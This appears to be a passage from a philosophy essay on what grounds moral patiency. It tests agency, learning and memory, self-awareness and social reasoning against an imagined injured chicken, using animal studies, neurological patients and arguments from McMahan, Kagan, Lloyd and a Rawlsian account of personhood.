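Whether the rats with damage to the striatum are a counterexample to Wilcox's view depends on how demanding Wilcox's kind of agency is. The rats pressed a lever for food that they then refused to eat, so they evidently still registered the food as nasty, but this didn't affect what they did to get it. If refusing to eat counts as acting on a motivating reason, as Wilcox could say, then agency is very easy to have, and a chicken that had lost the ability to pass a devaluation test would still have it. If it doesn't count, the rats look like a counterexample, assuming that they found the food unpleasant and didn't merely reject it by reflex.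 Either way, failing the devaluation test is not a good reason to conclude that an animal feels nothing.

Newborn babies support the same conclusion. A hungry baby probably doesn't yet represent crying as a way to get milk, but we don't doubt that it is uncomfortable when it cries. Wilcox's claim might still be true of desire in a looser sense, since the baby presumably wants its discomfort to stop. But wanting a feeling to stop and working out how to stop it are different abilities, and the injured chicken has lost only the ability to work out how.

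### People who stop acting on their own

The nearest human comparison is auto-activation deficit. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, the neurologist Dominique Laplane first described it in 1981. It typically follows damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, on both sides of the brain. Patients may sit for hours without speaking or moving, and say their minds are empty. But when someone prompts them, they can often hold a conversation, solve problems or play a game.

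These patients rarely start anything themselves, but they can still work towards an outcome if someone else gets them started. Their loss is almost the opposite of that of the habit-bound chicken, which starts things all the time but never for the sake of the outcome.

Coefficient Giving's report quotes a description of one patient who spent days doing nothing without getting bored. Muehlhauser uses this to make Phenumb more realistic by imagining Joan, a keen chess player with the condition. If prompted to play, she can explain that she took a queen because it helps her to win. But judging by the published cases, she would probably report no satisfaction, and no disappointment if she lost her own queen. Muehlhauser doesn't think anything bad happens to Joan when she loses the queen. Part of him still wants to say that her goals matter, even if she will never again feel pain or pleasure,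 but he doubts that he should trust this impulse.

Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study in which Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients from REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid. Some patients reported dreams, although their minds were blank during the day. So a person who starts no thoughts of her own while awake can still have experiences.

Some patients also recover. One man developed the condition at 26, after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. He did nothing unless prompted and said he had no emotions. Three years later he was going shopping and choosing films to watch, and he said his emotions were stronger and he was dreaming again. His initiative and feelings had improved together, but his planning had hardly changed, and he still had great difficulty with complicated plans.

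This is only one case, and the man had widespread brain damage. But it suggests that a lack of spontaneous activity is a more worrying sign than a lack of planning. We should still be careful about treating even that sign as proof that someone has no experiences, because this man could tell his doctors what it was like, and no one thought he had stopped being a moral patient during the years when he did almost nothing.

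### The chicken with only habits

Suppose the vet's chicken has lost its goal-directed agency and nothing else. It still has reflexes and habits, can form new habits, and registers things as good or bad. It would look completely normal in its own pen. The vet could detect the loss by letting it eat a new kind of grain from a blue bowl for a few days, then making it ill after it eats the same grain somewhere else. A healthy hen might immediately stop going to the blue bowl. The injured one would walk over as usual, take a peck, and spit the grain out.

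The habit would fade after enough disappointing visits, because the chicken can still learn from what happens to it. But its behaviour would adapt to changes more slowly than before, often only after it had made the same mistake several times.

The way the chicken spits out the grain matters much more than the wasted walk, because it suggests that the chicken still finds the grain unpleasant and so still has the capacity that made us think it was a patient. Other evidence doesn't depend on goal-directed agency either. A hen with a broken breastbone could come to prefer the enclosure where it was given a painkiller just by finding the place more attractive than before, without working out that going there would bring relief. So most of our evidence of felt valence remains even if an animal lacks goal-directed agency.

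Our credence that the chicken is a moral patient should therefore fall only slightly. One reason to lower it is that there is some chance that goals are a ground of patiency in their own right. Another is that damage to the parts of the brain that support goals might have affected feeling too. But the first reason is weak for an animal that may never have had very sophisticated goals, and the vet can investigate the second by checking how the chicken responds to food, injury and warmth.

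We should be more concerned about a chicken that resembled the patients with auto-activation deficit. It might stand in one place all day, eat if someone put its beak in the grain, and walk if someone nudged it. This could mean that it had lost only the ability to start actions on its own, or that nothing felt good or bad to it any more. We could ask a human patient which was true, but the vet would first have to prompt the chicken to act, and then check its reactions as with the bird that had stopped eating.

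## Learning and memory

Much of the evidence about what chickens feel depends on their ability to learn. The hens with broken breastbones, for instance, could choose the enclosure where they had been given a painkiller only because they had learned its colour. But an animal that can't learn might still have feelings. Some researchers think one demanding kind of learning shows that an animal is conscious, but simpler kinds occur in plants, in spinal cords cut off from the brain, and in patients who show no sign of awareness.

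### Kinds of learning

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to something harmless that keeps happening. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, describe experiments on mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. After repeated drops of water the leaves stopped folding, but they still folded at the touch of a finger, so the plant had not run out of energy.

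In classical conditioning, a creature learns that one event predicts another. If a tone always comes just before a puff of air to the eye, a person will start to blink at the tone. In the easier version, called delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops first, often a second or so earlier, so the nervous system has to keep some record of the tone until the puff arrives.

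In instrumental learning, a creature learns from the consequences of its behaviour. Mason and Lavery use the term only for changes to a response the animal already makes, such as bending a leg for longer. They use "operant learning" for cases where an animal acquires an arbitrary new action, such as pressing a lever.

Episodic memory is memory of a particular past event: what happened, where and when. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms, which the jays prefer. After four hours, the jays looked for the worms. After five days, jays that had learned that worms go bad over time looked for the peanuts instead. They must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago, though this doesn't show that they relived hiding the food. Forkman's hens needed to remember only which food was where, not when they had found it.

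Hardly anyone thinks that habituation or any kind of conditioning is a ground of moral patiency. A thermostat doesn't matter more morally because it learns when its owner gets up. At most, these kinds of learning are markers. Episodic memory is slightly more plausible as part of a ground. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that we owe respect to any "subject-of-a-life", a being that has, among other things, feelings, desires, memory and a sense of its own future. But he offered this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so his view leaves open that an animal without memory could still matter morally.

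### Open-ended learning as a marker of consciousness

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that what they call unlimited associative learning is a marker of consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give five criteria for it:

- The animal can learn about compound stimuli, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell.
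- It can learn about novel stimuli, which neither trigger a reflex nor already mean anything to it.
- It is capable of second-order conditioning. Once a rustle has come to predict a beetle, a shadow that comes before the rustle can become a sign too, and so on in long chains.
- It is capable of trace conditioning.
- It can quickly change the value it gives to something, for example when a food that used to be good makes it ill.

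This learning is "unlimited" in the sense that an animal could never form all the possible associations in one lifetime.

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from research on the origin of life. The chemist Tibor Gánti listed capacities that most biologists would agree are together enough for life, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for one capacity that requires all the others. The corresponding argument about consciousness is:

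1. A living thing is conscious if it can do eight things: share information widely within its brain, combine features into whole objects, attend selectively, represent the world and its body, integrate information over time, evaluate things, act through a body, and distinguish itself from its surroundings.
2. Unlimited associative learning in a living thing requires all eight.
3. So a living thing that learns in this way is conscious.

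The first premise is attractive because it doesn't imply that any of the eight capacities is necessary for consciousness. People who disagree about which of them matters can still agree that having them all is enough. The second premise is plausible for most items on the list. For example, an animal could hardly learn about buzzing black-and-yellow objects without combining sounds with colours. Birch and colleagues limit the argument to living things because they accept that people might design a machine that learned this way without most of the eight capacities.

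They conjecture that most vertebrates can learn in this way, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honey bees. For birds, they cite pigeons, which have passed separate tests of second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compound stimuli.

The absence of this kind of learning is much weaker evidence than its presence. Birch and colleagues say that we can use it to identify animals that are conscious, but not animals that aren't. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, add that babies are conscious before they show such learning, which requires memories they have not yet built up. For babies, an active brain of the right kind is enough for consciousness. If an injured chicken can no longer learn in this way, we know only that it has lost at least one of the many things such learning requires. It might have lost the ability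 to store new memories, which isn't a separate item on the list of eight.

### Objections to the proposal

Higher-order theorists reject the first premise. They hold that a creature is conscious only if it represents its own mental states, and that it could do all eight things without representing them. Birch and colleagues reply that these theorists have no convincing evidence that consciousness requires this. The reply is fair, but someone who gives higher-order theories some credence should be less confident in the marker.

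A more pressing problem is that nobody seems to have tested the link with consciousness directly. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch 2019), a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, discusses a study by Ottmar Lipp and colleagues in which people learned to fear pictures that were followed by a shock, even though the pictures appeared too briefly for them to notice. In another study, people seemed to learn which names went with which pictures of professions without being aware of either. So people can apparently learn about novel, compound stimuli without awareness. But neither study looked for second-order conditioning, so neither refutes the proposal.

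The evidence about animals has a similar gap. Honey bees can learn about compound visual patterns and can do second-order conditioning with smells, but Birch knew of no one who had checked whether they could do both at once. If people can manage some of the parts without awareness, we can't infer consciousness from those parts alone. The joint paper accepts that researchers have usually studied the parts separately. It predicts that people can't learn in all five ways about something they never consciously noticed, and if they can, the proposal is wrong.

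*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests one reason to expect this. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, may be the clearest example of a system that evolved for flexible learning, yet it might do much of its work unconsciously.

Even if the proposal is right, it is about consciousness in general, not specifically about feeling good or bad. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, use "sentience" broadly, to include sight and smell. Mason and Lavery warn that evidence of one sort of experience is weak evidence of another, since people who can't feel pain may see and hear perfectly well. Unlimited associative learning requires an animal to evaluate things, but evaluation can be unfelt, as in the experiment with the flashed faces. A chicken that consciously saw a mealworm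 and evaluated it would probably feel something about it, but that is a further assumption.

### Learning without a brain

Experiments on rats show how much learning can happen without help from the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes experiments in which a surgeon cuts a rat's spinal cord so that signals from its hind legs can't reach its brain. The rat then lies in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When that leg straightens, the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit, which triggers a shock to a muscle in the leg. The shock makes the leg bend and stops once it has bent.

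*Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes the three groups of rats researchers use to check whether the leg's position matters. "Master" rats get a shock only when their own leg is straight. Each "yoked" rat gets a shock whenever its master does, whatever its own leg's position. A third group gets no shocks.

According to *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury*, the master rats learn within a 30-minute session to keep the leg bent, and so get fewer shocks. The yoked rats get the same shocks at the same times but don't learn this, so the shocks alone can't explain what the masters learn. The researchers later give both groups, and a third group that had no shocks before, control over the shocks. The masters learn faster than the third group, and the yoked rats still fail to learn.

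In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs which had been unable to stop a series of shocks often failed to escape later ones, even when they could. Psychologists called this "learned helplessness" and used it as a model of depression. The yoked rats show a similar pattern in legs that are cut off from the brain, and a person with a completely severed spinal cord feels nothing in her legs. So although the dogs may well have been miserable, this pattern is not enough to show despair, or any feeling at all.

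However, the spinal cord's learning is limited. Birch points out that the shock in these experiments was a simple stimulus that already triggered a reflex, so the learning fell far short of unlimited associative learning. Mason and Lavery found no evidence that a spinal cord can acquire an arbitrary new action. They also mention that decerebrate rats could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, while rats that had lost only their cortex could. A chicken learning a complicated new action is therefore better evidence of a mind than a chicken learning to hold its leg differently.

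### Conditioning in unresponsive patients

Trace conditioning once looked like a good test of awareness. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that when there was a gap between a tone and a puff of air to the eye, people learned to blink at the tone only if they realised that it predicted the puff. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned whether or not they realised this.

If trace conditioning requires awareness, it might reveal awareness in patients who can't speak. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes at times but show only reflexes. Patients in a minimally conscious state do a little more, such as following an object with their eyes. Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues (2024), in *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state*, touched a patient's finger for about two seconds, waited briefly, and then pressed painfully on the nail.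 They did this up to three times to see whether the patient would start to pull away at the touch. If not, they tried again without the gap.

Eighteen of 28 minimally conscious patients learned to pull away in one version or the other, but only one of 24 patients in a vegetative state did. That patient's brain activity suggested he had richer mental abilities than his behaviour showed. All five patients who had recently emerged from a minimally conscious state also pulled away.

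These results show that anticipating pain tends to go with other signs of awareness, but they can't show that the patients who anticipated pain were conscious, because doctors also diagnose the minimally conscious state from behaviour. Sangare and colleagues conclude only that part of the cortex was working. The test also missed ten of the minimally conscious patients, so failing it is fairly weak evidence that someone is unaware.

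Other studies have found learning in patients who seemed less likely to be aware. Sangare and colleagues mention one in which 8 of 29 patients in a coma after a lack of oxygen showed signs of trace conditioning in their brain activity. In *The Trace Conditional Learning of the Noxious Stimulus in UWS Patients*, researchers measured sweating and heart rate in patients in a vegetative state. Nine seemed to learn to anticipate something painful, and eight of the nine later became minimally conscious.

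Some of these patients may have had experiences that nobody could detect, or a damaged brain may be able to learn to link two stimuli separated by a gap without any experience. The patients' later progress doesn't settle this, since a less damaged brain would be more likely both to learn and to recover. But Mason and Lavery report trace conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs and in sleeping people, which weakens the claim that such learning always requires awareness.

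### People with amnesia

We have much clearer evidence that someone can fail a test of learning and still be a moral patient. According to Sangare and colleagues, patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain typically can't learn to associate two events separated by a gap in time, though they can when the events overlap. These patients often have profound amnesia and may forget a conversation within minutes, but they can tell us that they are bored, amused or in pain.

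*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes an experiment by the psychologist Édouard Claparède, who hid a pin between his fingers and pricked a woman with amnesia as he shook her hand. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pin. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people with such memory loss, reports that they feel emotions and can learn which experiences are good or bad for them.

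In 2010 Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed sad and happy film clips to five people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus. The patients soon forgot most of what they had seen, but they went on feeling sad or happy. A patient could be upset without knowing why, and her sadness still mattered even though she had forgotten the film.

So episodic memory is not necessary for moral patiency. The evidence is less direct for learning in general, because these patients can still learn in other ways, as Claparède's did, and we have no reports from anyone who has lost every form of learning. But it seems that a pain can hurt without leaving a lasting trace. Some sedatives stop people from forming new memories while leaving them awake enough to complain during an operation. If a surgeon offered to skip the painkiller because you would remember nothing afterwards, you would have good reason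 to refuse.

Losing the ability to hold information for a second or two might be more serious. Mason and Lavery describe people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they can't see objects in part of their visual field. When they reach for such an object, they still open their fingers to about the right width, but they can't do this if they have to wait two seconds first. This suggests that conscious sight is connected to keeping information available briefly. People with amnesia can usually still do this, for example by repeating a telephone number to themselves. If a chicken lost this ability too, we would have more reason to doubt that it was conscious.

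### How memory changes what can harm an animal

Even if memory isn't a ground of moral patiency, it affects the ways an animal's life can go well or badly. A hen that remembers a painful visit to the vet may be frightened when she sees the carrier again. If she can't form new memories, she will still suffer during the visit, but she won't learn to dread the next one. She also can't become attached to a new companion or come to look forward to a new treat.

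Some harms could be worse for a being that can't learn or remember. A healthy hen gets used to a noisy fan, but one that can't habituate may be as frightened the hundredth time as the first. A person with severe amnesia who asks after her dead brother may grieve again when told he has died, as if hearing it for the first time.

Memory may also affect how bad it is for an animal to die. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that the strength of an individual's present interest in continuing to live depends partly on how closely its mind is connected to the mind it will have later. His "unconnected individuals", who lack such connections, would have very little stake in their future. If he is right, painlessly killing an unconnected animal might harm it less than killing a connected one, but this gives us no reason to care less about hurting it now.

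A chicken with this injury still has some connection to its past and future. It can no longer learn new things, but it keeps what it already knew. It may still prefer its old perch and fear the dog that bit it last year, and it will have the same preference and fear tomorrow.

### A chicken that can't learn

Such a chicken would seem normal for much longer in its old pen, where it needs to learn very little, than in a new one.

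| Situation | In its old pen | In a new pen |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Goes straight to the feeder | Has to search for the feeder every time |
| Other hens | Gives way to birds that beat it before the injury | Keeps challenging a stranger that always wins |
| Harmless noises | Ignores the tractor it got used to long ago | Panics whenever the new fan starts |
| Electric fence | Avoids the one it touched when it was young | Touches the new one again and again |
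| Bitter insects | Leaves the familiar kinds alone | Pecks at a new kind, spits it out, then pecks at the next one |
| Sore leg | Limps and rests it | Limps and rests it |

Several of the chicken's failures in the new pen suggest that it still has feelings. It panics at the fan and spits out the beetle, apparently because it finds them unpleasant, but it can't use the experience to avoid them next time.

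The vet would find it harder to check whether this chicken is in pain than with the other injured chickens. Offering it a choice between two coloured enclosures would be useless, because it couldn't learn which one went with the painkiller. The vet would have to rely on how it behaves at the time. Some immediate reactions are poor evidence, since Mason and Lavery report that even decerebrate chicks gave different calls when they were warm and when they were cold. A reaction that outlasts the painful stimulus is better evidence, because decerebrate rats cry out and turn towards an injury but go back to grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. If the chicken keeps protecting its leg, stays away from food it would normally rush to, and returns to normal after a painkiller, it is probably in pain.

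The cause of the loss matters too. Birch and colleagues predict that an injury that damages one part of unlimited associative learning will usually damage others, so the vet should check whether the chicken can still attend to things, recognise whole objects and choose between them. Losing every kind of learning would be very strange, because even a severed spinal cord can learn. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that spinal cord learning depends on signalling similar to that involved in brain learning, so a chemical fault might stop connections between nerve cells throughout the body from changing. This could leave the chicken's present experience largely intact, unless the fault also disrupted ordinary signalling. Very widespread brain damage would be more worrying, but a chicken with that much damage probably wouldn't behave normally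 even in its old pen.

If the vet finds that the chicken still attends, chooses and reacts to injury as before, our credence that it is a moral patient should fall only slightly. We can no longer use learning to find out what it feels, and the injury that stopped it learning may also have affected its feelings. But people with amnesia give us good reason to think that an animal can suffer without remembering it. This chicken may need more protection than a healthy one because it will never learn to stay away from the fence.

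## Social reasoning, self-awareness and other complex capacities

A hen in a flock needs to know which birds will beat her in a fight, and it helps if she can guess how an unfamiliar hen will behave. Complex capacities like these are probably not required for moral patiency, since newborn babies are moral patients without them. They might still affect how much a being matters, and people often treat them as a reason to care more about an animal.

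### Thinking about minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others see, know, want or believe. In a common test for children, a boy in a story puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. When an experimenter asks where the boy will look, most three-year-olds say the drawer, because that is where the chocolate is. Most five-year-olds realise that he still thinks it is in the cupboard. Social reasoning includes theory of mind and simpler skills, such as working out who outranks whom.

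Metacognition is keeping track of one's own mental states, for example by noticing that one is unsure of an answer. Researchers can test for it in animals by offering them a safe option. In 2011 Nakamura and colleagues trained pigeons and bantams (small chickens) to find a target on a screen. Each bird then chose between a risky option, which was rewarded only if the bird had been right, and a safe one. At least some of the birds chose the safe option more often after mistakes. They may have felt unsure, or they may only have learned that certain displays often led to mistakes.

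Self-awareness can mean anything from sensing where your legs are to thinking about your life as a whole. The best-known test is to mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches the spot. In 2023 Hillemacher and colleagues found that roosters fail this test, then tried one that suited the birds better. A rooster that sees a hawk usually gives an alarm call if another chicken is nearby, but tends to keep quiet if it is alone. When a hawk's silhouette passed overhead, the roosters called much more often if they could see another rooster than if they could see only their own reflection. Perhaps they recognised themselves, or perhaps they saw a strange bird that copied their movements and did not seem worth warning.

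### What chickens work out about each other

Hens can learn about a stranger by watching it fight. In a 1996 experiment by Hogue, Beaugrand and Laguë, a hen watched a stranger fight a bird that already dominated her, and then met the stranger herself. If the stranger had won, the hen did not attack it and gave in quickly when it attacked her. If the stranger had lost, she was much more willing to fight it, and won about half the time.

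Inferring rank from other birds' fights looks like good reasoning. If a bird beats a rival that beats you, it will probably beat you too. But if one bird beats both you and a rival, you can't tell which of you two is stronger, so it may be worth finding out. A hen could behave much the same way, though, by following a simple rule, such as avoiding any bird she has just seen win. Andrews points out that species from fish to apes can pass tests of this kind of inference, and that associative models can explain how. She also denies that such inferences are the kind of thinking that matters in any major moral theory.

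In 2011 Edgar and colleagues directed puffs of air at chicks while their mothers watched. The hens' hearts beat faster, and they became more alert and preened less, although puffs directed at the hens themselves hardly bothered them. The psychologist Lori Marino suggests that a hen puts herself in her chicks' position and realises how the puff feels to them. Andrews suggests instead that the hens had learned that the air puffer was mildly annoying and reacted as they would to any threat to their chicks. She notes that hens which had not felt the puff themselves showed no such reaction. This fits her explanation well, since hens that could read their chicks' distress directly would not have needed to feel the puff first.

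Even if Andrews is right, the experiment is relevant to moral patiency. It is weak evidence of theory of mind but better evidence of valence, because a hen that treats a threat to her chicks as a threat seems to register it as bad, whether or not she has any idea what the chicks feel.

Marino's other example is deception. A rooster that finds food usually attracts hens by moving his head and calling, but a low-ranking rooster may leave out the call when a dominant male is paying attention. Andrews calls this tactical deception, meaning that an animal does something normal for its species in a situation where others are likely to misread it. Intentional deception would require the rooster to want the other male to believe something false, but he may only have learned that he gets chased if he calls when a dominant male is paying attention.

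### Whether chickens are aware of themselves

Lamey (2012), in *Primitive Self-consciousness and Avian Cognition*, argues that chickens have a basic form of self-awareness that makes it worse to kill them. He builds on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's account of newborn babies, which has three conditions:

- The creature has a body schema, a largely automatic system for controlling its posture and movement.
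- It distinguishes itself from others.
- It recognises that another individual is the same sort of thing as itself.

Bermúdez relied on experiments in which an adult stuck out her tongue while a baby had a dummy in its mouth. When the experimenter took the dummy out, the baby stuck out its own tongue. Since it could not see its own face, it apparently had to match what it had seen to what it could feel, and to grasp that it could make the same movement. Lamey adds a fourth condition, a minimal ability to think of oneself as existing through time. He considers this important because a being with desires about its future has more to lose by dying.

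Lamey's main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Nicol and Pope. Hens learned that food of one colour was good and food of another was inedible, and after a week they almost never pecked at the bad colour. Each hen then watched her chicks eating in the next pen. Some chicks ate the good colour, and others ate the bad colour, which the researchers had made edible for them. When a hen saw chicks eating the bad colour, she scratched and pecked at the ground more vigorously, which is how hens show chicks what to eat. Lamey thinks she must have had some awareness that the chicks were creatures like her, doing what she had once done.

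His evidence for a sense of the future comes partly from the hens that waited longer for a bigger meal and partly from a 2002 study by Taylor and colleagues. Five hens learned that pecking a lit screen would bring food only once six minutes had passed. They pecked relatively little in the first two minutes and most between six and seven and a half minutes.

Lamey gives good reasons to think that these hens were not acting purely on instinct. The bad colour differed from hen to hen, for instance, so each hen must have been using what she had learned. But this does not show that she was aware of herself. If a hen has learned that blue food is nasty, seeing some near her chicks could trigger her display without any thought that the chicks resemble her. The comparison with babies has also become less helpful. In 2016 Oostenbroek and colleagues reported testing 106 babies repeatedly during their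 first nine weeks and finding no evidence that they imitated anyone.

Lamey's moral argument depends on the principle that if a feature makes a life morally significant, a primitive form of it does too, to a lesser degree. This is plausible for pain, since mild pain matters a little, but less plausible for features that matter because of what they make possible. A primitive form of such a feature may not make any of those things possible. If self-awareness matters because it lets someone plan a life, being able to anticipate the next six minutes may not give a hen's life even a little of that significance.

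Lamey concludes that we should give chickens the benefit of the doubt and be "slow to kill" them. He would allow killing one to save a human life, but not just because we like the taste. This conclusion is about how strong a reason we need for killing a chicken. He assumes that chickens are sentient and that we should avoid hurting them, so his critics can reject everything he says about self-awareness and still accept that chickens are moral patients.

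### The argument from human cases

The best reason to think that a being can be a moral patient without complex capacities is that some humans are. The argument is short:

1. Newborn babies, and probably some people with severe cognitive disabilities, have no theory of mind, cannot reflect on themselves and cannot reason about how to live.
2. They are moral patients.
3. So a being can be a moral patient without any of these capacities.

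The first premise clearly holds for babies, but it is harder to know what severely disabled people can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone lacks all such capacities. People who spend a lot of time with someone who at first seemed unresponsive often discover interests and moods they had missed. McMahan thinks people who lack them all very probably exist, because the brain develops gradually and its development could stop at any stage. The argument requires only one clear case, though, and babies provide it.

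Hardly anyone rejects the second premise. Some philosophers doubt that babies or severely disabled people have full moral status, which includes strong rights against being killed or used in dangerous research. But these philosophers can consistently think it is wrong to hurt such people for no good reason.

Andrews argues that if a theory counts babies as having moral standing in their own right, it cannot exclude chickens merely because they lack self-control, episodic memory or an understanding of other minds. The conclusion follows, but it does not establish that chickens are moral patients, because babies might matter because of something else that chickens lack.

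### Potential, species and family ties

Philosophers have tried to explain the moral status of babies and severely disabled people in ways that would leave chickens out.

One suggestion is that babies matter because they have the potential to develop complex capacities. Joel Feinberg objected that the potential to have a feature does not entitle you to the treatment that goes with having it. A medical student is a potential doctor, but she isn't yet allowed to prescribe drugs. Also, some humans never have this potential in any sense that would distinguish them from many animals. Matthew Liao therefore appeals to the genetic basis for moral agency, which people can have even if an injury or illness prevents them from ever becoming agents. But almost all human embryos have this genetic basis too, so anyone who thinks early embryos have a much lower status than babies will find Liao's view too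 inclusive.

Another suggestion is that someone has full moral status if she belongs to a species whose members are normally rational. McMahan finds it mysterious how facts about some individuals could determine how we should treat others who are different. Lloyd (2021) gives a counterexample in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*. Suppose that a scientist splits humanity into two species that cannot interbreed. By coincidence, the whole next generation of the first species is born with a severe cognitive disability, as are a few members of the second. If status depended on what was typical of one's species, the disabled members of the first species would matter less than equally disabled members of the second, which is hard to accept.

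A third possibility is that moral status depends on relationships. T. M. Scanlon says that being born to a human gives us a strong reason to treat someone as we treat other humans. This explains why parents might have special duties to a child with a severe disability, but it makes the child's status depend on who is judging it, since intelligent Martians would have no such tie to her. If her status depended on closer family ties instead, she could lose it when her relatives died.

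These suggestions may help explain why all humans should have equal rights, but they do much less to support the claim that complex capacities are necessary for being a patient at all. A newborn orphan with an incurable condition who will live for only a week has no potential to become a rational adult and no family, but it would be terrible to leave her in pain. Her being human may give us an extra reason to help her. But anyone defending the claim would have to say that her pain matters only because she is human, and that exactly similar pain in another creature would not matter at all.

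### Whether complex capacities make a patient matter more

Complex capacities might not be needed for moral patiency but still increase how much weight a patient's interests deserve, which is a separate question from how likely a being is to be a patient.

It is uncontroversial that the same pain can do more harm to a person than to an animal. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, lists several ways this can happen. The pain can keep a person from more valuable activities and affect more of her later life, and she may understand that it will get worse. Philosophers disagree about whether equal suffering without these side effects matters less in a simpler being.

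McMahan thinks we have a reason to prevent suffering because it is bad in itself, and that we may have a further reason because of the nature of the individual who suffers. One way to combine these reasons is to multiply the amount of suffering by a number that reflects the individual's status. Suppose a being with no memory or desires is about to suffer 100 units of pain, and a person is about to suffer 90. If the person's status doubles our reason to help, her 90 units count as 180 and we should help her first, though the other being's 100 still count in full. Shelly Kagan instead gives persons a multiplier of 1 and animals a fraction, so 10 units of suffering count as only 5 in an animal with half a person's status. McMahan prefers his own version because it never gives suffering less weight than its badness warrants.

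McMahan has a stronger intuition about killing. Suppose that a 20-year-old will die without an organ transplant. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig that would otherwise live for ten years, or from a man who has only a few days left and refuses to donate. The pig would lose more by dying, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, and he explains this by the man's higher moral status.

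McMahan is much less sure about pain. He remembers the agony of having kidney stones and imagines a stranger who tosses a coin to decide whether to relieve his pain or an animal's equally terrible pain. He doubts that, if the animal won, he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status. He ends up thinking that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's, but probably not much less.

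Lloyd thinks an animal's pain matters as much as an equal human pain. Kagan had asked readers to imagine a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and he thought it more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd agrees, but only because toothache interferes with friendship, study and other valuable activities that a mouse isn't capable of. He suggests a different case, in which a person walking along doing nothing in particular stubs her toe, and a dog stubs its toe just as painfully. Both pains are unexpected, brief and immediately forgotten. Lloyd thinks the person's pain is no more important than the dog's in this case. Kagan at first agreed when Lloyd described the case to him, but later felt some inclination to count the human's pain for more.

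This is a better test than the toothache, because it removes most of the side effects. But as Lloyd acknowledges, it can't rule out every view on which status affects how much pain matters. Status might have an effect too small to notice for a stubbed toe but large for serious suffering.

Lloyd also argues that anyone who ranks humans above animals faces a dilemma. If status depends on an individual's actual capacities, some severely disabled people will have about the same status as a dog. If it depends on something else, it is hard to see why that other thing should matter. Kagan tries to avoid the dilemma by also counting capacities that an individual could have had. A person who suffered brain damage before birth could easily have been rational, whereas a dog could have been rational only if the world were very different.

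The most natural defence of Kagan's idea is that bad luck should not take away someone's moral status. Lloyd replies with an example of two poor girls. One's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, and the other's family has been poor for generations. The first girl came much closer to being rich, but this gives us no more reason to help her than to help the second, so nearly having had something does not seem important in itself.

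This is a convincing objection to Kagan's solution. Lloyd suggests a simpler alternative, in which all beings with sentience, or perhaps with basic wishes and preferences, have equal status. But his view has trouble explaining common judgments about killing. As he admits, many people would take one healthy rabbit's organs to save five other rabbits, but would refuse to do the same to a person. So the argument that complex capacities raise a being's status is stronger for killing than for pain.

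### Persons and fellow citizens

Complex capacities may also matter because they make it possible to live together on fair terms. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) defends a version of this view drawn from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a person has two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to keep them. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes her life worthwhile. On this view, anyone with both powers is a full and equal member of society for the purposes of political justice.

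These powers are a sensible basis for citizenship. Without a sense of justice, someone could not be relied on to cooperate fairly, and without a conception of the good, she would have nothing to gain from cooperating. The two powers also explain why we owe other people reasons as well as kind treatment. If your neighbours want to close your road, they should be able to justify it to you, even if the closure would cause you no distress.

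Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. They think that acting from principles of justice means following them reliably, even when breaking them would bring some benefit, and that a being could do this without feeling anything. A conception of the good doesn't have to be about feelings either. They give the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. An AI system could therefore in principle be a person without being sentient, although they doubt that any current system has these powers.

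If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, complex capacities could be enough by themselves for a high moral status. The example of the artist is the weakest part of their argument. She may not care about being happy, but she can presumably still be frustrated when a painting goes wrong, so she doesn't show that a being with no feelings could have a good of its own. They would answer that citizens disagree about such questions, so a political account of persons should not take sides on them. This is a good reason not to make citizenship depend on a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't settle whether anything matters to a being without feelings.

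The account also allows for moral patients who are not persons. Rawls thought that we owe animals compassion and humanity, though not justice. He counted babies as persons because they would normally develop the two powers, and admitted that people who permanently lacked them might present a difficulty. A chicken has neither power, before or after its injury, so on this view it was never a fellow citizen, but it may still be a moral patient.

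### What people in six countries think

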